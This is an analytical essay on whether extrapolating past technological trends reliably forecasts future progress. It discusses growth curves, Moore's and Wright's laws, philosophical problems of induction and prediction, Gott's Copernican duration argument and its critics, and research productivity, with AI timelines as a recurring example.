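# Does past technological acceleration predict future technical progress?

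## The question and the two answers to it

Technological forecasting means estimating what future technology will do, what it will cost and when it will arrive. Forecasters who work with numbers often extrapolate by fitting a line or curve to a technology's past record and extending it into the future. People have long disagreed about whether to trust this method. Some argue that the past cannot reliably predict the future, because progress depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Others argue that research effort produces results about as dependably as any production process, so a long record of improvement is good reason to expect more.

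Thomas McCabe's *Singularity Objections* (2008) contains a version of this dispute. It is a set of objections and replies posted to SL4, a mailing list about the "singularity", a hypothesised period in which technology changes too fast for people to foresee what comes next. One objection is that extrapolating graphs "doesn't prove anything" and does not show that artificial intelligence (AI) will come. McCabe concedes that nobody has certain evidence of AI in the near future, then argues from causes: processing power is growing, brain scanning is improving, and with enough computing power programmers might evolve an artificial mind without understanding how it works. Another objection is that war or exhausted resources might delay progress. McCabe answers this one from the historical record, writing that technology has grown exponentially over the past few centuries, with very few exceptions,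 and that even the Second World War did not slow it.

In his reply about processing power, McCabe gives reasons why a trend should continue, and a critic can check each of them. His reply about past centuries is itself an extrapolation, so it will not persuade anyone who already distrusts extrapolation. He does not compare research with a production process in this exchange.

Other sceptics go further than McCabe's objector. David Sanford Horner, in *Googling the Future*, calls profound scepticism the only rational response to futurism, and argues that forecasting has problems beyond poor technique and thin evidence. If he is right, better data would not help. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, makes a narrower criticism of the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion.

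### Four claims in one

People who say that technological progress is predictable may mean any of four things:

1. Technology will go on improving.
2. It will improve at the rate at which it improved in the past.
3. The rate itself will go on rising.
4. A particular invention will arrive by a given date.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the next. Even plain improvement is not universal. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three energy sources. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled since the first commercial plants. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Knowing only that technology improves would not have been enough to predict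 these differences.

Knowing that a technology will keep improving is also not enough to predict how fast it will improve. If the price of a solar module falls by 10% a year, a module will cost about an eighth of today's price in twenty years. If the price falls by 5% a year, it will cost more than a third.

A constant rate of change is not evidence of a rising one. If a technology's cost has fallen by the same percentage every year for fifty years, that is, if anything, evidence against acceleration in that technology. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) found a related confusion in discussions of the singularity, where the school he called "Accelerating Change" makes both a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change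 follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. People who hold the core claim distrust the recent past as the sceptic does, but they conclude that more change is coming than most people expect. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a later defence of the idea against philosophical critics, also separates a weak version from a strong one and finds the arguments for the weak version considerably more forceful.

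Predicting the date of an invention requires the most assumptions. A cost curve can predict when a quantity, such as calculations per dollar, will reach a given level. To date an invention, the forecaster must also know how much of that quantity it needs and that nothing else is missing. The computer scientist John McCarthy rejected that last assumption in Sawyer and McCarthy's *The Reality Club* (2002), a set of replies to Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of exponential forecasting. McCarthy agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he refused to give a date because he thought it required fundamental conceptual advances. These might take five years or 500, though he doubted they would take 500. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, was also sceptical. According to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, he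 argued in a 2008 magazine article that a singularity was unlikely ever to occur.

### The shapes of growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year and reaches 1,024 times its starting value in twenty years. If it doubles every three years, it grows by about 26% a year and reaches about 100 times its starting value in the same period. A forecaster who gets the direction right but mistakes a two-year doubling time for a three-year one is therefore off by a factor of about ten after two decades.

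In the strict sense, acceleration is a rise in the percentage growth rate, as when a doubling time shortens from three years to two. Many writers use the word more loosely for any exponential curve, because the yearly additions keep getting bigger even though the percentage rate stays constant. The label "Accelerating Change" covers both uses.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level reached. Suppose a quantity grows at 5% a year at a level of 1, 10% at 2 and 20% at 4. The first doubling takes ten years, the next five and the one after that two and a half, and the curve goes to infinity in year twenty, a point mathematicians call a singularity. No real quantity can become infinite, so its growth must depart from the curve before then. Not everyone who forecasts a technological singularity has this curve in mind. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always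 Near'*, says his metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, and not to a point of infinity.

An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The table includes an S-curve that initially doubles about every two years and has a ceiling of 1,000. All the curves in the table start at 1.

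| Year | Exponential, doubling every 2 years | Exponential, doubling every 3 years | Hyperbolic, infinite in year 20 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 10 | 2 | 31 |
| 15 | 181 | 32 | 4 | 153 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 102 | no finite value | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1,024 | no value | 970 |

After ten years the S-curve is only 3% below the exponential with the same start, a gap that ordinary noise in the data would hide. After thirty years the exponential is more than thirty times higher. The hyperbolic curve stays below the two-year exponential until about a week before it becomes infinite. Curves that fit past data well can therefore give very different forecasts, and *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, notes that successful extrapolation depends on choosing a suitable curve. Theodore Modis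 thinks the choice is easy. One heading in his *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* reads "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". Even if he is right, a forecaster still has to estimate the S-curve's ceiling, and early data contain very little information about it.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a short-range forecast about chips. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, looked at the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. That number had been doubling about every year, and he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He expected the pace to hold over the short term and called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years. He sounded like a believer in research as production when he wrote of raising the share of devices that worked,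 "Only the engineering effort is needed." According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page on the law, Moore noted in 1975 that advances in manufacturing and design had borne out his projection, and he then slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years. Improvement continued at a slower rate, which over ten years means a 32-fold gain instead of a 1,024-fold one.

Later researchers generalised the law to other technologies, hypothesising that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond write this as $p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$, where $p_0$ is the initial unit cost, $p_t$ the unit cost at time $t$, and $\mu$ the rate of change, which is negative for an improving technology. The rate varies widely between technologies. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites a range from 3.1% to 65% a year for improvements in performance. Performance takes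 more than two decades to double at the lowest rate and less than a year and a half at the highest.

Wright's law relates progress to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, rather than to time. It is the hypothesis that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) gives the formula as performance $= B N^w$, where $N$ is cumulative production and $B$ and $w$ are positive constants that depend on the technology. If performance means units per dollar and $w$ is 0.32, each doubling of $N$ raises performance by about 25% and cuts cost by about 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Theodore Paul Wright proposed the relation in a 1936 paper on the cost of airplanes, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points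 out that he considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Applying his law to solar cells or computers, whose designs keep changing, extends it beyond the case he considered.

The two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that they are mathematically equivalent as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, then cost falls by about 7% a year, which is the kind of steady decline Moore's law predicts. When production growth slows, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate.

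Wright's law is closer to the production-process view, since it ties progress to human activity, though that activity is manufacturing rather than research. The distinction between time and effort matters just as much for research, where steady progress can depend on a steep rise in inputs. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so that only a vast increase in capital and labour kept Moore's law going.

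### What "reliable" could mean

The two sides often apply different standards of reliability. If a reliable forecast is one that cannot fail, no extrapolation is reliable, and McCabe's objector is right. But that standard is too strict. Production processes also fail it, since machines break and suppliers go bankrupt, yet people still treat a factory's output as predictable.

A much lower standard is that the forecast does better than chance, which in practice means beating a naive guess, such as that nothing will change. That guess is hard to beat for coal prices, but it would have been a bad one for solar modules, whose price has fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980. A forecast can beat a naive guess and still be too rough for planning a power station.

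A forecaster might instead ask whether extrapolation does better than rival methods. The main rival is expert opinion, which has sometimes failed badly. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares two quantitative methods and finds that forecasts from Wright's law only slightly outperform those from Moore's. Tsai and colleagues say that no method is generally accepted as superior, partly because the choice depends on the available data and the user's needs.

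Farmer and Lafond choose calibration as their standard. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. They imagine a sceptic who asks, "How do we know that the historical trend will continue?", and reply with probabilities based on the errors that a simple rule would have made on 53 technologies. They put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. They accept that trends sometimes break, and they test their forecasts against errors that include past breaks.

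Calibration seems the fairest of the four standards, because a forecast can still have value by that standard even if the sceptic is right about any single case. But a forecast can be well calibrated and still have error bars so wide that they exclude almost nothing. Checking calibration also requires many similar cases. Dozens of technologies have long cost records, but the first human-level AI, if it comes, will be a single event, so people who forecast its date have to argue that some other set of cases is similar enough.

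### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Philosophers, most notably Karl Popper, have argued that nobody can predict knowledge that people do not yet have. This argument applies less to forecasts of cost trends than to predictions of when particular inventions will appear. Economists have modelled research with an idea production function, an equation that relates the output of new ideas to research effort and the existing stock of ideas, and have measured how much a given effort yields. Their results directly test the comparison with a factory. Backtests, which make forecasts using only data up to a past date and compare them with what followed, show how well past rates persist. Histories of trends that broke, levelled off or jumped show how such forecasts go wrong. Growth data covering centuries or millennia provide the main case for a rising rate.

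One kind of test checks published forecasts whose target dates have passed. For example, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known predictions to assess whether AI predictions are reliable. The last kind uses the AI trends that forecasters are extrapolating now, for which part of the outcome is still unknown.

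## Philosophical arguments about predicting future knowledge

### Hume and Goodman

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past. Every such conclusion assumes that the future will resemble the past. Nobody can prove this by logic alone, because the world's regularities could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Nobody can prove it from experience either, because anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past because it always has is already assuming it. Philosophers call this the problem of induction and still have no agreed solution.

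If Hume is right, forecasters have no non-circular reason to believe that solar modules will keep getting cheaper, that their price will stay the same, or even that the sun will rise. His argument is therefore no reason to distrust technological forecasts more than other forecasts. Sceptics who point out that trends have often broken before are also reasoning from past to future, so the problem of induction cannot settle their dispute with forecasters.

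The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), raised a problem that bears more directly on fitting curves. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but emeralds first examined in 2030 would be green under the first generalisation and blue under the second.

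Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as an artificial word with a date in its definition, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" is defined by swapping green and blue in the definition of "grue". People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that "green" is favoured because people have long used it in predictions that came true, and he called such words entrenched.

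Goodman's problem arises in technology forecasting because the same past data fit curves that predict different futures. A device that cost $100 ten years ago and costs $50 now will cost $25 in another ten years if its price falls by a constant percentage each year, but it will be free if the price falls by a constant dollar amount. More data would rule out at least one of these patterns, but countless other curves would still fit, including exponentials and S-curves that diverge only later. Entrenchment explains why forecasters assume a constant percentage, which has worked well for computer chips, but it gives them much weaker grounds for using the same curve for nuclear power stations. Goodman's point is harder to set aside than Hume's because forecasters must explain why they prefer one continuation of the data to another.

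### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, had an argument that does single out forecasts involving new knowledge. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that social scientists can predict the course of history by discovering the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was a main target. The preface contains a five-step summary, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, analyses in detail. In paraphrase it runs:

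1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course that history will take.
4. So there can be no theory of history that does for history what theoretical physics does for planets.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

Popper considered the second step decisive. He argued that if knowledge really grows, people cannot have today the knowledge they will acquire only tomorrow. He admitted that this was not yet a proof, and he gave a more formal argument in a later book, *The Open Universe*, crediting the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. According to this argument, a scientist or calculating machine trying to predict its own future results has to do the work that produces a result before it can have the result, and by then there is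 nothing left to predict. McDonough connects the premise to Popper's wider view that the world is less like a clock than like a cloud, with no hidden mechanism that would make its long-run behaviour calculable.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outrun food supply, causing mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and managing land, and he expected too little progress. Someone who had extrapolated steady improvement in farming would have come closer to the truth. If Popper's argument undermines forecasts that rely on future discoveries, it equally undermines forecasts that assume there will be none, so a sceptic who uses it to predict a slowdown has misapplied it.

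Popper also limited his conclusion. He allowed predictions, such as those economists make, that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and said he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge may influence events. New knowledge clearly influences technology, so his argument applies to technological forecasts. How far it applies depends on how much of the growth of knowledge its second step covers.

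Popper's argument works best against predictions of what a discovery will contain, because when an invention consists of a radically new idea, anyone who describes it fully has already invented it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and so invents the wheel by answering.

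Even if nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, people may still be able to predict the rate of improvement. A life insurer can estimate how many of its 100,000 customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, Farmer and Lafond gave probabilities for the price of solar modules in 2030 without describing any improvements engineers would make in the meantime, so they did not need future knowledge. Popper's second step covers the growth of knowledge in general, but his reason for it applies only to the content of that knowledge.

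A defender of Popper could reply that the rate of progress depends on the content of future discoveries. Progress will slow if the remaining improvements are few or hard to find, and nobody can check how many are left. This is a serious reply, but how much it matters depends on how progress comes about. When a cost falls through hundreds of small improvements, a forecaster's ignorance of each one may largely average out, as the insurer's ignorance does. This averaging isn't possible when progress depends on a single breakthrough, so Popper's argument is stronger there. A good example is McCarthy's refusal to predict a date for human-level AI, which he thought needed fundamental conceptual advances.

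Some effects of technical progress are easier to predict than others. Moore's 1965 article listed home computers and portable communications equipment among the likely results of cheaper components, and he was right about both. Forecasters can often predict what people would do with more of something they already want. They are much worse at foreseeing the effects of an invention that nobody has yet conceived, for the reason Popper gave.

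### Virmajoki's case against the received view

Many philosophers assume that the future of science is unpredictable. Veli Virmajoki, a philosopher at the University of Turku, questions this assumption in *Unpredictability of the Future of Science*. He finds surprisingly few explicit arguments for it, and thinks most of them rest on the idea that anyone who predicts a discovery has already made it.

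MacIntyre's argument is one version, and Virmajoki takes another from the philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro that applies even when the concepts are already available. Suppose a theory implies that scientists will find some new fact. If they don't yet believe the fact, they lack enough justification for the theory, so they can't use it to predict the discovery. They may accept the theory once they have found the fact, but by then the discovery has already happened.

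This second version seems too strong. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict an unknown element resembling aluminium, and estimated its atomic weight and density. Another chemist discovered the element, gallium, four years later. Mendeleev could not be certain, but he had considerable justification before the discovery, which is all a forecast needs. His success does not count against MacIntyre's version, since chemists already had the concept of an element.

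Virmajoki objects instead that the arguments presuppose radical change in science. If present theories were completely secure, predictions based on them would not risk undermining themselves. He claims only that how much science will change is an open question, and he proposes working out what would follow from different assumptions about it.

He also argues that exact results are not the only thing worth knowing about future science. Governments that pay for expensive fusion experiments can't predict whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but they can expect the experiments to be good enough to answer that question. A forecast that researchers will learn whether something works is often a better basis for a decision than a forecast that it will work.

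Virmajoki still objects to treating the prediction of particular events as the goal. Events depend on their surroundings, individual decisions and accidents, so he recommends studying the range of contexts in which they might occur. In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* (2023), he applies this to choosing which research programmes deserve further work. He argues that people can compare standards for selecting research across many possible futures without knowing which will occur. This is his reply to critics who, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, had argued that such choices are self-defeating because successful research may overturn the standards used to select it.

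Virmajoki's case shows that the received view is narrower than many people suppose, but it offers less support for extrapolation. He accepts that the arguments against predicting discoveries are strong, and a set of scenarios does not by itself include probabilities. A planner who knows that solar prices might halve, stall or rise still has to decide how much weight to put on each possibility.

### What can license a projection

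Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law of physics holds everywhere and at all times, whereas a trend, such as population growth, lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Popper thought that historicists' central mistake was to forget those conditions and treat trends as laws. He thought trends could still be useful, because someone who can name the conditions can make the kind of conditional prediction he allowed.

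In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani uses the distinction between laws and trends to argue against forecasts of advanced AI. The essay responds to Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that forecasting AI differs from forecasting the climate only in degree, because both use laws and trends. Daniel said that a climate scientist can project warming if present tendencies continue, and an AI forecaster can calculate when a brain's worth of computing power will reach a given price if Moore's law continues. Masrani replies that the two differ in kind, because astronomers can rely on gravity to predict the return of Halley's Comet in 2061, but nothing guarantees that transistor counts will keep doubling. Masrani compares projecting such a trend to extrapolating a small child's growth in a straight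 line, which would predict a height of fifty feet at age fifty.

Masrani is right that Moore's law is not guaranteed to hold, but Daniel's statement about computing power was conditional, so it did not need that guarantee. The contrast with climate science is also less sharp than it looks, because projections of warming in 2100 depend on future emissions, which no law of physics determines. The fact that trends stop is not enough to predict when one will. People reject the forecast about the child as absurd because they know how children grow, and a general suspicion of trends adds very little to that reason.

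The philosopher John Norton bases his theory of induction on this sort of background knowledge. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he argues that there are no universal rules for reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that facts about each subject determine which inferences are justified. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point. An inference of the same form about wax would not be justified, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

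On this view, Goodman's question can often be answered in particular cases, though not in general. Moore's knowledge of the manufacturing process supported his ten-year projection in this way. Norton adds that people can control the risk in an inference by investigating the facts that justify it. Forecasters would do this by checking whether the causes of a trend are still operating.

Critics object that people also use induction to learn the facts that license inductions, so each fact needs another to support it. Norton responds that tracing this chain only leads back through ordinary science, each piece of which has its own evidence. Whether or not this answers Hume, technology forecasters face a different, practical difficulty, which is that they often do not know why a cost has fallen at the rate it has and so have no well-established cause to cite.

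A forecaster can look at how similar trends have behaved, but must then choose a reference class, the set of cases to count as similar. Every case belongs to many such sets. A solar module is an energy technology, as are coal and nuclear power, and the costs of those two have not fallen over the long run. It is also a semiconductor product, and the costs of such products have often fallen very steeply. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which class the forecaster chooses. Narrowing the class until every member closely resembles a solar module leaves too few cases to generalize from.

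No choice of reference class is neutral. Norton's theory suggests grouping cases by shared causes, which helps when people know those causes. Farmer and Lafond pooled their 53 technologies, which needs less theory but assumes that the next technology will behave like those in the pool. For human-level AI, the reference class could be tasks that computers have already mastered or inventions that enthusiasts have promised for decades, and people cannot tell from the past record which to use.

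### Armstrong's test of alternative histories

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a test for patterns that have no known cause in *Non-causal models* (2012). He asks whether the pattern would survive plausible changes to history. When someone uses past trends to predict an outcome, Armstrong looks for ways history could have gone differently that would have changed the trends, and therefore the prediction, but not the actual outcome. He also looks for ways the outcome could have changed without the trends changing. If either is easy to find, the trends and the outcome probably have little to do with each other.

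Armstrong's toy example is a theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517. A large asteroid landing in the English Channel would have made the prediction fail without changing the theses. A defender of the theory would protest that it implicitly excluded asteroids. Armstrong welcomes this protest because the defender then has to state hidden assumptions and argue about causes.

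Armstrong applies the test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats hunting, farming and industry as successive jumps in the growth rate and infers that another jump is due. Armstrong thinks the dates of these jumps could easily have been different. A different climate might have delayed farming, and better crops might have hastened it. He also imagines humans descended from a hibernating species, with brains so easy to preserve and slice that scientists could have copied them in computers by the 1970s. Hanson's next jump would then have come earlier, although the data behind his forecast would have been the same. Armstrong concludes that the model fails, and that Kurzweil's, which draws on the whole history of evolution, fails for similar reasons.

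Moore's law holds up much better when Armstrong imagines different histories. He supposes that Intel went bankrupt early, that nobody discovered photolithography, or that demand for computers was weaker, and he sees no clear reason for the law to fail in any of these cases. It had already survived changes in technology and in what people used computers for.

Armstrong calls his method informal and subjective, and commenters on his article identified two weaknesses. One suggested that the method only tracks the number of trials, which was about four for Hanson and 25 for Moore's law. Another pointed out that after a couple of million years of hunting, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years. If so, the date of farming's invention may have been much less accidental than Armstrong assumed, although the end of the last ice age is a possible common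 cause.

The pass he gives Moore's law has a further problem. He says himself that nobody really knows what causes it, and that this prevents people from using other knowledge to imagine it failing. A pattern can therefore pass the test because it is robust or because nobody understands it. A failure seems more informative than a pass, since a pattern fails only when someone can describe a specific history in which it breaks.

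### Predicting from age alone

When a forecaster has neither a cause nor a convincing reference class, one proposal is to use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has. The physicist J. Richard Gott (1993) gave a general argument for a rule of this kind. He took the Copernican principle from astronomy, the idea that people should not assume they occupy a special place in the universe, and applied it to time. If the moment at which someone observes a process is not special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the process's lifetime.

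Let $t_p$ be the age of the process at that moment and $t_f$ the time it has left. The fraction of its life already passed, $t_p/(t_p+t_f)$, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The time left is at least $Y$ times the present age if this fraction is no more than $1/(1+Y)$, so $P(t_f \geq Y t_p) = 1/(1+Y)$. With $Y = 1$, the probability is one half. With 95% probability, the time left is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. Taking the human species to be 200,000 years old, Gott put its remaining life at between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. Adding the species' present age gives the total lifespan of 0.2 million to 8 million years in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

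Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to people who dismiss fast AI progress because every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Alexander agrees that growth must eventually level off, but says we can't infer from this when it will happen, and he lists cases in which forecasters announced the levelling-off too early. He writes that the best way to predict the timing is to understand the underlying process. For example, forecasting an epidemic requires knowing how fast the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people can catch it. He offers Lindy's law as the default for people who think they lack this kind of understanding.

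He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Gott's formula gives these figures for other periods:

| Further years | Chance that a seven-year-old trend has ended by then |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |
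| 273 | 97.5% |

Alexander describes seven further years both as the median and as what to expect "on average", but only the median is correct under this distribution. Half of all such trends would end within seven years, but some of the rest would last so long that the mean is infinite. If every trend ended by age 100, the mean would be about 19 further years. With a limit of 1,000 years it would be about 35, and it keeps rising with the limit.

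"It will last about as long again" gives different forecasts depending on whether seven further years is the median or the mean. Gott's argument supports the median, which gives the trend a 22% chance of ending within two years. In another distribution of the same general type, called a Pareto distribution, the mean is seven further years and the median is about three. The chance of surviving two more years is then $(7/9)^2$, so the trend has a 40% chance of ending within that time.

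Alexander uses the rule to estimate how long a trend will last before it changes shape, and a trend can change shape by speeding up, so the 22% is also not the chance of a slowdown. The rule gives no information about how fast AI will improve in the meantime.

The result also depends heavily on the start date. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, which would lower the chance of an end within two years to 18%. Someone who thought a distinct phase began in 2024 would get 50%, and someone who saw AI as a continuation of the growth in computing since 1965 would get about 3%. This is the reference class problem again, since the forecaster has to decide which process's age to use.

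### Is the present a random moment?

The physicist Carlton Caves argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's derivation does not work. He accepts that an observer who finds a process under way, without knowing when it began, is equally likely to be at any point in its life. But this observer cannot predict anything, because Gott's rule bases its forecast on the present age, which the observer does not know. Once the observer learns the age, Caves argues, they should take the probabilities they had already assigned to different total lifetimes, remove the lifetimes shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest. This calculation does not use the Copernican principle. For example, if people know that a process always lasts exactly ten years and they find one that is seven years old, they can conclude that it has three years left.

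To test Gott's confidence in his rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department in 1999. Six were more than ten years old, and by Gott's rule each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If Gott had believed the rule applied to these dogs, he should have expected to win $3,000. He declined, saying that he did not make bets and that the rule applied to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. By the middle of 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

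Gott tested his 95% formula by predicting how long each of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993 would remain in office. He reported a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still open. That is very close to what he predicted, but it does not answer Caves's objection, because Caves agrees that the rule works across a large group chosen without regard to age. Half of any such group will be in the first half of their time in office. It does not follow that a leader already known to have ruled for forty years has an even chance of ruling for forty more. The predicted intervals are also extremely wide, with the upper limit more than 1,500 times the lower one.

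In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend the main idea behind Gott's reasoning. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been erupting for minutes and another for years. It would be much more surprising to see the second stop just as the visitor arrived than to see the first stop, so the visitor should expect the second to go on for longer. Monton and Roush (2001) had called Gott's reasoning self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying that he now thought Gott's reasoning was mostly right.

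Monton and Kierland restate Gott's argument in Bayesian terms, as a rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The visitor begins with probabilities that favour no particular time scale, whether minutes or years, and updating them on the present age gives Gott's formula. Monton and Kierland accept that people seldom know so little. For example, it would be silly to apply the formula to a colleague's class that has a fixed finishing time. The formula also gets the relation backwards for people past infancy, who are likely to have less time left the older they are.

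Gott's method assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its life, which is not always true. He warned against using it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guests are there because the marriage has just begun. Technological trends may pose a similar problem, because people start to analyse a trend when it becomes striking. This may happen just before the trend peaks, as journalists and investors crowd in, or early, while most of the growth is still to come. Without knowing which is more common, it is hard to say whether Gott's figure is too high or too low.

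The philosopher Elliott Sober goes further and rejects the idea of a default. He argues that whether observers arrive at random moments is an empirical question, and that someone who has no data should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that data are not always available, and that Sober would have to be equally unsurprised to see either geyser stop. Their reply is persuasive about geysers, but it depends on an intuition, which Sober need not share, about what should surprise people who know nothing.

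In practice, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Caves concedes that Gott's rule is the best bet when a person cannot identify any time scale, and Monton and Kierland concede that other information should override it. They still disagree about how often people cannot identify a time scale. Caves thinks people can identify one for most human institutions and creations. His example is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while giving every team the same chance each year made it 26%. They won in 2005. One result cannot show which method was better, but Gott's rule does not account for players and managers turning over much faster than once in 79 years.

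Trends in technology usually have time scales like this too. Companies can increase their spending at a given rate only for a limited time, and factories and power stations take a known number of years to build. Alexander reports that forecasters who model AI in detail think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years, and he offers his 22% to readers who do not trust those models. Caves would advise such readers to keep watching the process, since current information about its progress is generally more useful than any probability they started with.

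## Research as a production process

Research can be as dependable as a factory only if luck averages out across many projects and a given amount of effort keeps producing about the same amount of progress. Luck does roughly average out, but the progress from a given amount of effort has fallen steeply in most fields that economists have measured.

### How luck averages out

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects a year, each with a 1% chance of success. It should expect one success a year, but in 37% of years it will have none. An industry that runs 10,000 such projects a year should expect 100 successes, and in about 95% of years it will have between 80 and 120. The industry's total is much easier to predict, even though each project is just as risky. The variation as a percentage of the expected total shrinks with the square root of the number of projects, so running 100 times as many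 projects makes it ten times smaller.

This is the best argument for treating research as dependable, because it doesn't require single discoveries to be predictable. But it assumes that projects succeed or fail independently. Real projects share methods, funders and regulators, so many can fail together. The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration approved about 46 new drugs a year on average from 2015 to 2024. If approvals were independent, a year with as few as 22 would almost never occur, but the centre approved 22 in 2016 and 59 in 2018. The average is still a useful forecast, though it needs wider error bars than it would if projects were independent. Averaging also helps much less when progress depends on a single breakthrough, because adding ordinary projects then makes little difference.

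### Lottery tickets and evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly argued in 1998 that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get faster computers. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether funders could then speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied that giving everyone's equipment to 1% of AI laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that by Moravec's logic progress would still have been faster.

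Moravec then built a simple model in which the cost of computing halves every year and human-level AI needs a million times the power of a workstation in year 1. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would each have enough power in year 20. If the same budget paid for only ten researchers, each could have a powerful enough supercomputer by year 14. But Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time, because many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets."

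He also compared engineering with evolution, which he estimated had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including failures. He inferred that engineers could do it with a feasible amount of trial and error, since they had already repeated much of evolution's progress. The comparison is some evidence that blind search can produce intelligence, but weak evidence about how long engineers will need. Any species able to study such a search must come from one that succeeded, so nobody knows how often they fail. An engineer's experiment also differs from an animal's life in the resources it takes and how much it teaches, so the number of survival experiments can't be converted into years of engineering.

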